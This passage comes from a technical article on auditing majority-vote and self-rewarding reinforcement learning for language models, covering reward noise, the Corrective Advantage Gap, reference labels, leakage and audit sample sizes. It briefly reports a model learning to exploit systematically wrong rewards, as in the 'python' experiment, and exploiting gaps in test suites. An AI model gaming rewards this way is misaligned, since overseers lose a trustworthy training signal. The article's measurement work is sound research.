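| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

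With 40% of groups reversed, only 60% of the test verdicts were right, but the model improved about four fifths as much as it did with true rewards. The all-zero reward at the start of this section was 87% accurate and would have produced no improvement. The small losses at lower noise are uncertain. With 20% of groups reversed, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from clean training ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it covers only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems.

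A smaller experiment on multiple-choice science questions gave a similar result. Qwen3 8B improved from 0.540 to a peak of 0.600 with true rewards and 0.603 with rewards reversed in 30% of groups, in one run each.

At a given $J$, it also matters how the errors are distributed within groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual rollouts instead of 10% of groups, Qwen3 8B's best score fell from 0.891 to 0.864, although $J$ was 0.8 in both cases. Reversing individual rollouts changes their order within a group, so the resulting advantages are neither the true ones nor their exact opposite. Only two runs used individual reversals, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

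#### A score of 0.781 from uninformative rewards

Plesner and colleagues also tested 25 combinations of error rates, with the FNR and FPR each set to 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% or 50%. With both at 50%, the highest score was 0.781. These rewards have $J=0$, so by the theory the model should not have learned to program from them. Judged by this score alone, however, the model made about 71% of the improvement it made with true rewards, which raised the score from 0.487 before training to a best of 0.900.

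The rewards still carried some information. A response without a code block received −0.25, and Plesner and colleagues left this penalty intact when they added noise, so the model could still learn to produce a code block from groups where only some responses contained one. Many early responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and the validation score includes the same penalty, so learning to finish and format a response raises the score even if the code is no better. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot separate improvements in formatting from improvements in programming using their records.

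The figure also comes from a single random seed, averaged over two records, and is the best of more than 20 evaluations during training. Picking the best evaluation favours lucky results, especially when scores swing widely. In the main experiment, four seeds with half the groups reversed had an average peak of 0.599 but an average late score of 0.355, below that of the untrained model. The grid added noise differently, so the main experiment is not an exact replication of it. The grid made two random decisions per group, one for false negatives and one for false positives. At 50% for both, a quarter of groups keep their advantages, a quarter have them reversed, and half have identical rewards and so no advantages. The average update is zero under either method, but the grid's updates vary less.

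With this method, swapping the two error rates leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged, so comparing runs with swapped rates gives an estimate of how much luck affects a peak. A run with an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 15% scored 0.860, while the run with these rates swapped scored 0.886. Differences of 2 or 3 points elsewhere in the grid therefore mean little, and we can't tell from the grid whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. The 0.781 is best read as the peak of a lucky run that learned at least partly from the formatting penalty. It isn't good evidence that a model can learn to program when $J=0$.

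#### Noise that depends on the response

Random noise is also the mildest kind of error. Gupta and Joshi distinguish it from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response. They describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong responses containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under true rewards. A model can learn to trigger an error like this, so a $J$ measured before training is little help in predicting what happens once it does.

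Wrong answer keys have a more gradual effect. Zhu and Kang replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, scores on five mathematics benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. Replacing labels this way resembles majority voting more closely than random flips do, because the wrong label is an answer the model already tends to give.

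$J$ also does not predict results equally well for every model. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though $J$ was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Why majority-vote errors are not independent

Independent noise takes the reward away from some correct rollouts and leaves it with others. A wrong pseudo-label takes it away from all of them. The FNR on that question is therefore 1. If $m$ is the majority share and $c$ the correct share, the FPR is $m/(1-c)$, which gives

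$$J=-\frac{m}{1-c}.$$

In the ten-rollout example with four 5s and two 7s, $J$ is −0.5. If the pseudo-label is right, every reward is right, so $J$ is 1. No question has a $J$ in between, as it could under random noise.

Combining the rollouts from many questions hides this split. Suppose the example above is one of two questions, and the other has six correct rollouts and a correct pseudo-label. Across both questions, six of the eight correct rollouts and four of the twelve incorrect ones receive a reward, so $J$ is 0.42. The update goes in the wrong direction on the first question and the right direction on the second, whereas independent noise with the same $J$ would slow learning on both. The error is also likely to persist, because a model whose most common answer to a question is wrong will probably elect that answer again. Plesner and colleagues redrew their noise each time a question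 came up, so over time most updates on it were right.

#### The correlation between proxy and true advantages

A better measure for a single question is the correlation between the advantages the rollouts received and those they would have received under the reference label. The two sets of advantages produce identical updates at +1 and opposite updates at −1. The formula below and the figures derived from it are an original calculation, not a published result.

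Let $r$ be the proxy reward and $r^*$ the true reward. When the pseudo-label is wrong, no rollout can match both it and the reference label, so $r\,r^*$ is always 0. The averages of $r$ and $r^*$ are $m$ and $c$, so their covariance is $0-mc$. Their variances are $m(1-m)$ and $c(1-c)$. Converting rewards to advantages only subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which does not change a correlation. Therefore

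$$\operatorname{corr}(A,\hat A)=\frac{-mc}{\sqrt{m(1-m)\,c(1-c)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{cm}{(1-c)(1-m)}},$$

where $A$ now holds the true advantages of the rollouts and $\hat A$ the proxy ones.

In the example with two 5s, one correct 7 and seven scattered answers, $m=0.2$ and $c=0.1$, so the correlation is about −0.17. Seventy per cent of the rewards are right, but the update makes the correct answer less likely relative to the pseudo-label. In the example with four 5s and two 7s, the correlation is −0.41. When every rollout gives either the pseudo-label or the correct answer, the correlation is −1.

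The seven lucky hits do not help because the update penalizes the correct answer, 7, exactly as much as the scattered wrong answers. Each rollout that answered 5 has a proxy advantage of +2, and every other rollout, including the correct one, has −0.5. Lucky hits bring the correlation closer to zero, but they cannot make it positive.

They do limit the damage. On a wrongly labelled question, the correlation is never further below zero than the share of wrong rewards, $m+c$. To see this, fix $s=m+c$. The correlation is most negative when $m=c=s/2$, where it equals $-s/(2-s)$, and this is never below $-s$. Averaged over all questions, the correlation therefore lies between

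$$\text{label accuracy}+\text{reward accuracy}-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{label accuracy},$$

provided that no correctly labelled question has unanimous rollouts and that questions without a defined correlation count as 0.

For the start of Zuo and colleagues' run, this gives an average correlation between 0.29 and 0.37. $J$ for all the rollouts combined was much higher. The range for $F$ above implies a value between 0.71 and 0.91, because there were many incorrect rollouts and few of them received a reward. The average correlation describes the updates better because GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same question.

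The average correlation can also be loosely compared with the noise experiments, where reversing a fraction $p$ of groups gives an average correlation of $1-2p$. A value between 0.29 and 0.37 corresponds to reversing between 32% and 36% of groups. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 8B lost 2 points when they reversed 30% of groups and about 8 when they reversed 40%, so the starting rewards on AIME 2024 were probably good enough to learn from. However, the tasks and models differ, and wrong pseudo-labels recur, unlike random reversals.

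The correlation is undefined in two cases. If no rollout is correct, the true advantages are all zero, but the proxy update still reinforces a wrong answer. If every rollout gives the same wrong answer, the proxy advantages are zero too. Both cases need a separate count because they include the questions the model gets most thoroughly wrong.

### The Corrective Advantage Gap

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, propose a closely related measure, the Corrective Advantage Gap. They wanted to know which wrong pseudo-labels were most worth replacing when reference labels are expensive. For a question with $G$ rollouts, the gap is the distance between the two advantage vectors:

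$$d=\lVert A-\hat A\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G}(A_i-\hat A_i)^2}.$$

A correct pseudo-label gives a gap of 0. Otherwise, because each non-zero advantage vector has a squared length of $G$, the gap depends only on $G$ and the correlation:

$$d^2=2G\,\big(1-\operatorname{corr}(A,\hat A)\big).$$

The example with a correlation of −0.17 has a gap of 4.83, and the one with −0.41 has a gap of 5.31. The largest possible gap for ten rollouts is 6.32.

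Substituting the formula for the correlation shows that the gap lies between $\sqrt{2G}$ and $2\sqrt G$ if the pseudo-label is wrong and at least one rollout is correct. If no rollout is correct, $A$ is zero and the gap is $\sqrt G$, provided that the rollouts disagree. Among questions with wrong pseudo-labels, those with at least one correct rollout therefore always rank above those with none. This suits the purpose, because a reference label cannot produce any advantages for a group in which every answer is wrong. If all the rollouts agree on one wrong answer, the gap is 0, the same as for a correct pseudo-label, so a small gap does not prove that the label is right.

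#### From advantages to gradients

The gap compares advantages, but training changes the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues connect the two by assuming that each update uses rollouts from the current model. The gradient is then a weighted sum over rollouts,

$$g(A)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i s_i,$$

where the vector $s_i$ describes the parameter change that would make rollout $i$ more likely. Let $\theta_g$ be the angle between the gradient from the true advantages and the gradient from the proxy ones. Wang and colleagues prove that

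$$\cos\theta_g\le 1-\frac{2}{4\kappa G/d^2-(\kappa-1)}.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the vectors $s_i$ spread over directions. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of their inner products, restricted to weights that sum to zero, as advantages do. If $\kappa=1$, the bound becomes an equality, $\cos\theta_g=1-d^2/(2G)$, and the cosine equals the correlation.

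A larger gap lowers the limit on how well the gradients can agree, but the limit can be loose. In the example with a correlation of −0.17, the cosine is also −0.17 if $\kappa=1$, but if $\kappa=10$, the theorem guarantees only that it is at most 0.75. The theorem rules out a positive cosine only when $\kappa$ is below 1.4. In real groups, $\kappa$ will often be larger than that, because two nearly identical rollouts have nearly identical vectors, which makes the smallest eigenvalue small and $\kappa$ large. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to distrust the update, but it does not prove that the gradient opposes the correct one. The theorem also covers only one question at a time.

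#### Evidence that the gap matters

Wang and colleagues tested the gap by correcting some of the wrong pseudo-labels during training. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics questions, with 8 rollouts per question. Correcting the labels with the largest gaps improved performance most. Training still collapsed when they chose which labels to correct at random, by the disagreement among the answers, or by the model's average probability for its responses. All four methods chose only from wrong pseudo-labels, so the benefit did not come simply from finding more errors.

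In the main comparison, the other methods could also use labels on questions that were already right. Correcting 20% of questions, chosen by largest gap, gave the 4-billion-parameter model an average of 34.95% on six benchmarks, compared with 32.15% for random choice and 41.14% for true labels on every question. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 35.46% with random choice to 39.51%, but the smallest model showed no benefit (22.76% compared with 22.86%).

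These results support using the gap to identify the most harmful errors, at least in mathematics and for models above a certain size. They do not show how much its exact value matters. With 8 rollouts, the gap for a wrongly labelled question is 2.83 if no rollout is correct and between 4 and 5.66 if at least one is. A simpler rule, choosing wrongly labelled questions that have a correct rollout, might work nearly as well. Computing the true gap requires the reference label, so a method for choosing which labels to buy has to predict the gap.

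### Which measure to use

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, or $J$ with a confidence interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For rewards without reference labels, they ask for reward accuracy as well as label accuracy. With majority voting, it is more useful to record whether each question's pseudo-label was right, along with its majority share and correct share. When the same rollouts are used for voting and training, every measure in the table can be calculated from these values and the number of rollouts.

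Confidence-based rewards can take many values, so error rates and $J$ require a cut-off. The correlation with the true advantages does not.

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the pseudo-label right? | Label accuracy | Treats all wrong labels alike |
| How many individual rewards are right? | Reward accuracy, compared with $1-c$ | High when correct rollouts are rare |
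| Do random errors leave a useful signal? | FPR, FNR and $J$ | Misleading when errors depend on the question or response |
| Does the update on a question favour correct rollouts? | Correlation between proxy and true advantages | Undefined when no rollout is correct or all rollouts agree |
| Which wrong label distorts the update most? | Corrective Advantage Gap | Zero when all rollouts agree on a wrong answer |

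## Choosing reference labels and keeping them separate from training

All of these measures compare the proxy reward with a reference label, so an error in the label becomes an error in the measurement. Reference labels can come from a benchmark's published answers, from experts, from running a program or checking a proof, or from a stronger model used as an auditor.

| Source | Cost | What a pass establishes |
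|---|---|---|
| Benchmark answers | Almost nothing, because the answers already exist | The final answer matches the published one |
| Experts | Paid time for every answer or response | A qualified person accepts the answer, and the reasoning if they read it |
| Execution or proof checking | Cheap to run, but the tests or formal statement take work to write | The program passes those tests, or the proof establishes that statement |
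| Stronger model | At least one model call per response | The auditor accepts the response, which means little unless its error rates are known |

Benchmark answers are the obvious choice of reference labels in mathematics. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DAPO-17k, a collection of mathematics questions with known answers. They set the rewards by majority vote and used the known answers only to measure reward accuracy. However, a benchmark covers only questions that somebody has already answered. Unanswered questions, which are the main reason for self-rewarding training, may be harder and have less accurate pseudo-labels.

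The program that compares answers also makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi survey results from Huang and colleagues, who found that when rule-based checkers accepted a mathematical answer, they were right at least 99% of the time, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. An audit outside mathematics can therefore show low accuracy for a model whose answers are mostly right.

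Experts can label questions that no benchmark covers, and can judge the working as well as the answer. At ten minutes per response, 300 responses take 50 hours. Experts also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of verdicts on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Two experts working independently can catch some of these errors. Neither should see the pseudo-label or a model's verdict before labelling. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed people the model judge's verdict, which biases their labels towards it.

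Execution and proof checking suit tasks where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For instance, a program can check an indefinite integral numerically at a few points. He and colleagues argue that compilers and proof checkers stay equally reliable as the model improves, because they don't depend on it. This is true of the checker, but a test suite can still have gaps. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80-fold, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Stricter tests can also be wrong. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed extended ones were incorrect. If tests are used only for auditing and not as rewards, the model gets no reward for exploiting their gaps.

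A proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, shows that a formal statement is true, but that statement may not match the original question. *JURY-RL* translates answers into formal statements automatically. Gupta and Joshi put the precision of its pipeline at 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

A stronger model can audit almost any task, but an answer key is usually better where one exists. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If these are error rates in the sense used above, $J$ is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the verifier. Additional model auditors add less information than their number suggests, because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models carried about as much information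 as two independent judges. Researchers therefore need to validate a model auditor against human labels before relying on it.

### Questions used in training and questions kept out of it

The audit set should include questions that the model trains on, with their reference answers withheld from the reward. Training on a question reinforces its majority answer, right or wrong, whereas votes on questions outside the training set change only because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Label accuracy can therefore fall on one group of questions while it rises on the other.

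In an extreme case, He and colleagues used a reward for confident responses to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 epochs each. On all six, the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. But the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on went from wrong to right. Anyone checking only those two problems would have concluded that the rewards were working well.

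The two test problems were favourable because, in an earlier experiment, training directly on either one had also corrected the model's answer to it. The result shows that the two kinds of question can diverge, but not how often they do.

Label accuracy on the training questions shows whether the model is receiving correct rewards. Accuracy on held-out questions shows whether the model's improvement carries over, and how accurate the pseudo-labels would be if training moved on to new questions. Suppose accuracy starts at 70% on both sets, then falls to 60% on the training questions and rises to 72% on the held-out ones. The model may still be improving overall, but a second pass over the training set would use worse labels than the first.

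For a fair comparison, researchers should randomly split one pool of questions into trained-on and held-out sets before training begins, and remove near-duplicates that would put the same problem in both. They should also sample responses to both sets from the same checkpoint, with the same number of votes and the same temperature. Reusing rollouts from the training log for the trained-on questions can mix votes from many versions of the model, because each question in a large training set may come up only once per pass. Resampling 200 questions with 64 rollouts each takes 12,800 responses per checkpoint.

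The number of reference labels an audit needs depends on the type of task. A known final answer works at every checkpoint, because a program can compare any new response with it. Unit tests and formal statements are reusable in the same way. A verdict on a free-form response applies only to that response, so each checkpoint needs new verdicts. Auditing 200 questions at ten checkpoints takes 200 known answers, but 2,000 verdicts for free-form responses, even with only one response per question at each checkpoint.

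### Errors in the reference labels

A wrong answer key usually makes the model look worse than it is. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, 80% of the pseudo-labels are right, and the two kinds of error are independent. If no pseudo-label happens to match a wrong key, measured label accuracy is 76%, and even a perfect model could score only 95%. A key that contains a common mistake can instead make the model look better than it is, because a pseudo-label with the same mistake counts as correct.

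Disagreements between the model and the key are a good place to look for errors. Of the answers marked wrong that Zhu and Kang collected from a model for their experiments on noisy labels, 16.4% turned out to be correct, either because the key was incomplete or because the checker had missed an equivalent answer. But rechecking only the disagreements can raise measured accuracy and never lower it, so a random sample of agreements needs rechecking too.

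Checkers that do more than compare text can still reject a correct answer written in a different form from the key. Cai and colleagues recorded an example with a question about the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The model answered 0.028672 and the key was 448/15625, which is the same number. Their rule-based checker rejected the answer, and so did TinyV, a small language model trained to catch such mistakes. Math-Verify, a library for comparing mathematical expressions, accepted it.

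A checker's verdicts depend on its settings as well as on which checker is used. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Changing the checker's version or settings partway through a run can therefore look like a change in the model, so researchers should regrade earlier checkpoints after any such change.

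A correct final answer can also come from invalid reasoning. On four-option multiple-choice questions, random guessing is right 25% of the time, and an answer key cannot distinguish those correct guesses from real solutions. If training is meant to reward valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi point out. To measure how often this happens, someone has to read the reasoning in a sample of accepted responses.

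### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

If an auditor's error rates are known, its verdicts can be corrected to give an unbiased estimate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to language models that grade responses.

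The correction uses the auditor's sensitivity, which is $1-\text{FNR}$, and its specificity, which is $1-\text{FPR}$. If $c$ is the true correct share and $J$ the auditor's own Youden index, the noise model above implies that the auditor accepts a share $u=\text{FPR}+J\,c$ of responses. Solving for $c$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

$$c=\frac{u+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

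Suppose an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 600 of 1,000 responses. The estimated fraction of correct responses is $(0.6+0.7-1)/(0.9+0.7-1)=0.5$, or about 500 responses. The auditor accepted about 450 of those and about 150 of the incorrect ones.

An imperfect auditor also understates changes. With the same error rates, a fall in the correct share from 80% to 60% would appear as a fall from 78% to 66%. The correction restores the full 20 points but increases sampling error because it divides by 0.6.

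The formula estimates the share of rollouts that are correct, or label accuracy if the auditor grades pseudo-labels. To estimate reward accuracy, the formula must be applied separately to rollouts that received a reward of 1 and those that received a reward of 0. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 rollouts received a reward of 1, and the auditor accepts 300 of those and 240 of the other 600. After correction, the estimated shares of correct rollouts are 75% and 16.7%, so 300 rewards of 1 and 500 rewards of 0 were right. Reward accuracy is therefore 80%, whereas the auditor's uncorrected verdicts agree with only 66% of the rewards.

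This calculation assumes that the auditor's error rates are the same for rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, which is doubtful for majority-vote rewards. A wrong answer that wins the vote is often a plausible mistake that a stronger model may make too. It is safer to estimate the error rates separately for each group.

#### When the correction fails

Poor estimates of the error rates can produce impossible results. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%, and sampling error could not explain most of them. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the estimate of specificity on one dataset came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which is a common remedy. The log should also keep the original value,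 because a negative estimate is a sign that the error rates may not fit the data.

The correction also fails when the auditor flags nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge flagged no defects, although people confirmed 23. On other batches, the available sensitivity was for recognising patterns of defects, but the judge flagged single turns. An auditor of pseudo-labels faces the same problem, because error rates measured on full responses may not apply to final answers alone.

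Researchers disagree about whether error rates can be measured once and reused. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays valid when the mix of correct and incorrect responses changes, if the auditor's verdict depends only on whether a response is correct. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this condition can fail badly. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its $J$ was 0.38 for a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 for a Gemma model's. In one comparison, sharing error rates between two models reversed the apparent order of their accuracies.

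Successive checkpoints differ less than Qwen and Gemma do, but training may still change how convincing the model's mistakes are. Suppose half the responses are correct throughout, while the specificity of the auditor above falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The auditor would then accept 70% of responses instead of 60%. Correcting for the old error rates would give an estimate of 67% correct, a false improvement of 17 points. Gupta and Joshi provide some evidence of such drift. They report that the specificity of a verifier working without reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it checked became stronger, although they did not measure this during training.

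The remedy is to collect some trusted labels at each audited checkpoint. These can update the error rates or correct the auditor's average directly. Suppose experts accept 50 of 100 sampled responses, while the auditor accepts 64 of the same 100 and 60% of all responses. The auditor's acceptance rate is 4 points higher on the sample than overall, so the sample is probably slightly easier than average, and the simplest adjusted estimate is $50\%+60\%-64\%=46\%$. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method, called PPI++, was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared error rates.

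### Appeals

An appeal is a second check of an answer that the first checker rejected. Cai and colleagues use appeals to estimate the false negative rate during training. Their rule-based checker grades every rollout, and TinyV rechecks a random share $s$ of the rejected ones. If it overturns $k$ rejections, there were probably about $k/s$ false negatives in total. With $P$ accepted rollouts, all assumed to be correct, the estimate is

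$$\text{FNR}\approx\frac{k/s}{k/s+P}.$$

Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 rollouts, TinyV rechecks 70 of the 700 rejected ones, and it overturns 7. Scaled up to all 700, that implies 70 false negatives and an FNR of $70/370$, or 19%. Cai and colleagues also smooth the estimate over recent steps. The formula in the paper's main text omits the accepted rollouts from the denominator, which would give an impossible rate of about $1/s$. Programmers should use the version in the appendix instead.

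When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with this method, 9.3% of rollouts were rejected and then sent to TinyV, which overturned 27% of those rejections. Some of its decisions were probably wrong. If it also accepted 5% of the truly incorrect answers in the example above, it would overturn about 10 rejections instead of 7, and the estimated FNR would rise from 19% to 25%.

With majority-vote rewards, the rollouts to recheck are those that received 0. If a question has one correct answer and the recheck shows that a rejected rollout gave it, either the pseudo-label is wrong or the vote treated equivalent forms of the answer as different.

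However, appeals cannot detect every wrong pseudo-label. When all the rollouts give the same wrong answer, as in the sucrose example, no answer is rejected and there is nothing to appeal. Accepted answers therefore need a separate check. Cai and colleagues audited both accepted and rejected responses in a later experiment because appeals did not provide a false positive rate. For majority voting, this check takes little work, since one verdict on the pseudo-label covers every rewarded rollout for that question.

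### How labels leak into training

Reference labels measure self-rewarding training properly only if they do not influence it. They can do so in several ways, some of which involve no mistake in the code:

- The reward function can read the answers. This is an easy mistake when engineers adapt code written for training with known answers.
- Engineers can use the answers to choose training questions, for instance by removing those with wrong pseudo-labels.
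- Successful appeals and purchased labels can correct the rewards, as in the methods of Cai and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues. This is a legitimate way to train, but the corrected questions no longer measure how accurate the model's own rewards are.
- Engineers can use audit results to select a checkpoint, decide when to stop or tune the settings.
- The model may have learned the questions and answers before self-rewarding training began.

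Selecting the checkpoint with the highest score can inflate the reported accuracy considerably. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true label accuracy of 60%, and each is scored on a separate random sample of 100 questions. The best score will be about 69% on average. Using the same 100 questions for every checkpoint correlates the scores, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the final checkpoint's score alongside the best one.

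Tuning has a similar effect, although it does not undermine every conclusion. He and colleagues tuned the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of rollouts while tracking accuracy against known answers. They then combined the most stable settings, and training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Using the labels this way favoured stability, which strengthens the finding of collapse. If training had remained stable, they would have needed to confirm that result on new questions.

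Leakage before training is harder to rule out. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that has memorized a benchmark may produce accurate pseudo-labels on it and much less accurate ones on other benchmarks. Questions published after the model's release avoid this problem.

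Engineers can test for direct leakage by saving a batch of rollouts, scrambling the reference answers and computing the proxy rewards again. If any reward changes, the reward code is using the answers. A safer design keeps the answers in a separate file that only the auditing script can open. To prevent leakage through people's decisions, engineers can use one set of labelled questions for tuning and deciding when to stop training, and keep another set that nobody uses until those choices are final.

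Published research rarely gives enough detail to judge whether an audit was sound. Gupta and Joshi surveyed work up to September 2026 and found that studies seldom describe a verifier well enough for others to reproduce its errors. They ask researchers to report the verifier's version and settings, describe the evaluation grader separately, audit the reference labels, and release the verdicts and code. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained models exceeded 32 billion parameters. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how companies audit the training of their largest models.

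## Deciding how many samples to audit and how often

An audit of some of the training questions only estimates label accuracy, because a different random choice of questions would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Over many audits, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly chosen questions have correct pseudo-labels, the usual interval is

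$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If label accuracy is 80%, estimating it to within 5 points at 95% confidence requires auditing $1.96^2\times0.8\times0.2/0.05^2$, or about 246, questions. Halving the margin takes four times as many. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error (here, the margin divided by 1.96) and the number of questions beside every score.

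The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of a large pool. If the training set has $N$ questions, the margin is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-n/N}$, so 246 questions out of 500 give a margin of 3.6 points. When researchers have answers to every question, as Zuo and colleagues did for the 30 questions of AIME 2024, there is no sampling error. Their 37% was the exact label accuracy on those questions at that step. As an estimate for similar competition questions, it has a margin of 17 points.

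The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 50 pseudo-labels in a sample are right, it gives 100% with no margin of error. Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval gives a more sensible range, from 93% to 100%.

### Detecting a fall between two audits

Most audits look for a change, which takes more questions than estimating a level, because both figures are uncertain. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Suppose researchers draw a new random sample for each audit and test at the 5% level. To detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power, each audit needs

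$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is about 290 per audit. The standard error of the difference is then about 3.6 points, so an observed fall has to exceed 7 points to be significant. A true fall of 10 points does so four times out of five. A fall from 80% to 75% takes nearly 1,100 questions per audit.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes this calculation. It was a response to a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard test sets in language research were too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers reported as significant.

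### Why eight rollouts are not eight observations

Reward accuracy has a verdict for every rollout, so 100 questions with 8 rollouts each seem to provide 800 observations. They provide far fewer, because one wrong pseudo-label can spoil several rewards at once. If $M$ questions have $G$ rollouts each and $\rho$ is the correlation between the correctness of two rewards on the same question, the data are worth

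$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{MG}{1+(G-1)\rho}$$

independent rollouts. The survey statistician Leslie Kish named the denominator the design effect. With $\rho=0.5$ it is 4.5, so the 800 rollouts are worth about 178. At a reward accuracy of 80%, the margin is 5.9 points, not the 2.8 that a count of 800 would suggest. Generating 64 rollouts per question instead of 8 raises the effective number only to 197, and no number of rollouts can raise it above 200. More questions help much more.

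For majority-vote rewards, the correlation follows from the identity between label accuracy and reward accuracy. The following is an original calculation. Let $a$ be label accuracy and $w$ the average share of wrong rewards on wrongly labelled questions. Then, for large groups,

$$\rho\ge\frac{a\,w}{1-(1-a)\,w},$$

with equality if $w$ is the same for every wrongly labelled question. At a label accuracy of 80%, $\rho$ reaches 0.5 when 56% of the rewards on wrongly labelled questions are wrong. At the start of Zuo and colleagues' run, where wrong answers scattered widely, the bound is only 0.05. If training concentrates the model's answers, $w$ grows and the correlation approaches 1. A margin based on the number of rollouts may therefore be roughly right early in a run and much too narrow later.

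The easiest way to get the right margin is to calculate reward accuracy separately for each question, then apply the standard error formula to those $M$ values. Label accuracy already has one verdict per question, but questions can also come in related groups. Miller found that accounting for these groups nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and tripled it on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. If a training set contains variants of the same problem, the unit to sample and count is the problem rather than the variant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

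### Auditing the same questions each time

Using the same questions at every audit removes much of the noise, because a difficult question is usually difficult at both checkpoints. The comparison then depends only on the questions whose labels changed. Let $b$ be the share that went from right to wrong and $g$ the share that went from wrong to right. Label accuracy has fallen by $b-g$, and the standard error of this fall is

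$$\sqrt{\frac{b+g-(b-g)^2}{n}}.$$

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test based on these two counts in 1947. If 13% of labels go from right to wrong and 3% go the other way, label accuracy again falls from 80% to 70%, and detecting the fall with 80% power takes 118 questions instead of 290. When the reference labels are final answers that can be reused, researchers need 118 of them in total instead of 580.

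The saving depends on how many labels change by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* analyses the sampling error in votes, which can flip a label even when the model has not changed. Suppose two separate votes are taken in the earlier example, where one wrong answer has a probability of 45% and the correct answer 35%. With 8 rollouts per vote, exactly one of the two votes gives the correct label more than 40% of the time. With 64 rollouts per vote, this still happens about 30% of the time. These flips go in both directions, so they cancel on average but widen the margin of error.

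Lowering the sampling temperature would make the votes more repeatable, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study. An audit has to reproduce the labels that training uses. If training votes with only 8 rollouts, adding more in the audit reduces noise but can also change the labels. Researchers can instead repeat the 8-rollout vote several times per question and average the results.

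If the questions in a fixed audit set happen to be easy, every audit will overstate accuracy by a similar amount, although changes between audits will still be informative. Engineers may also start to tune the run to those questions. Replacing some of the questions at each audit, as many labour-force surveys do with households, limits both problems while keeping most of the benefit of pairing.

### Sampling by majority share

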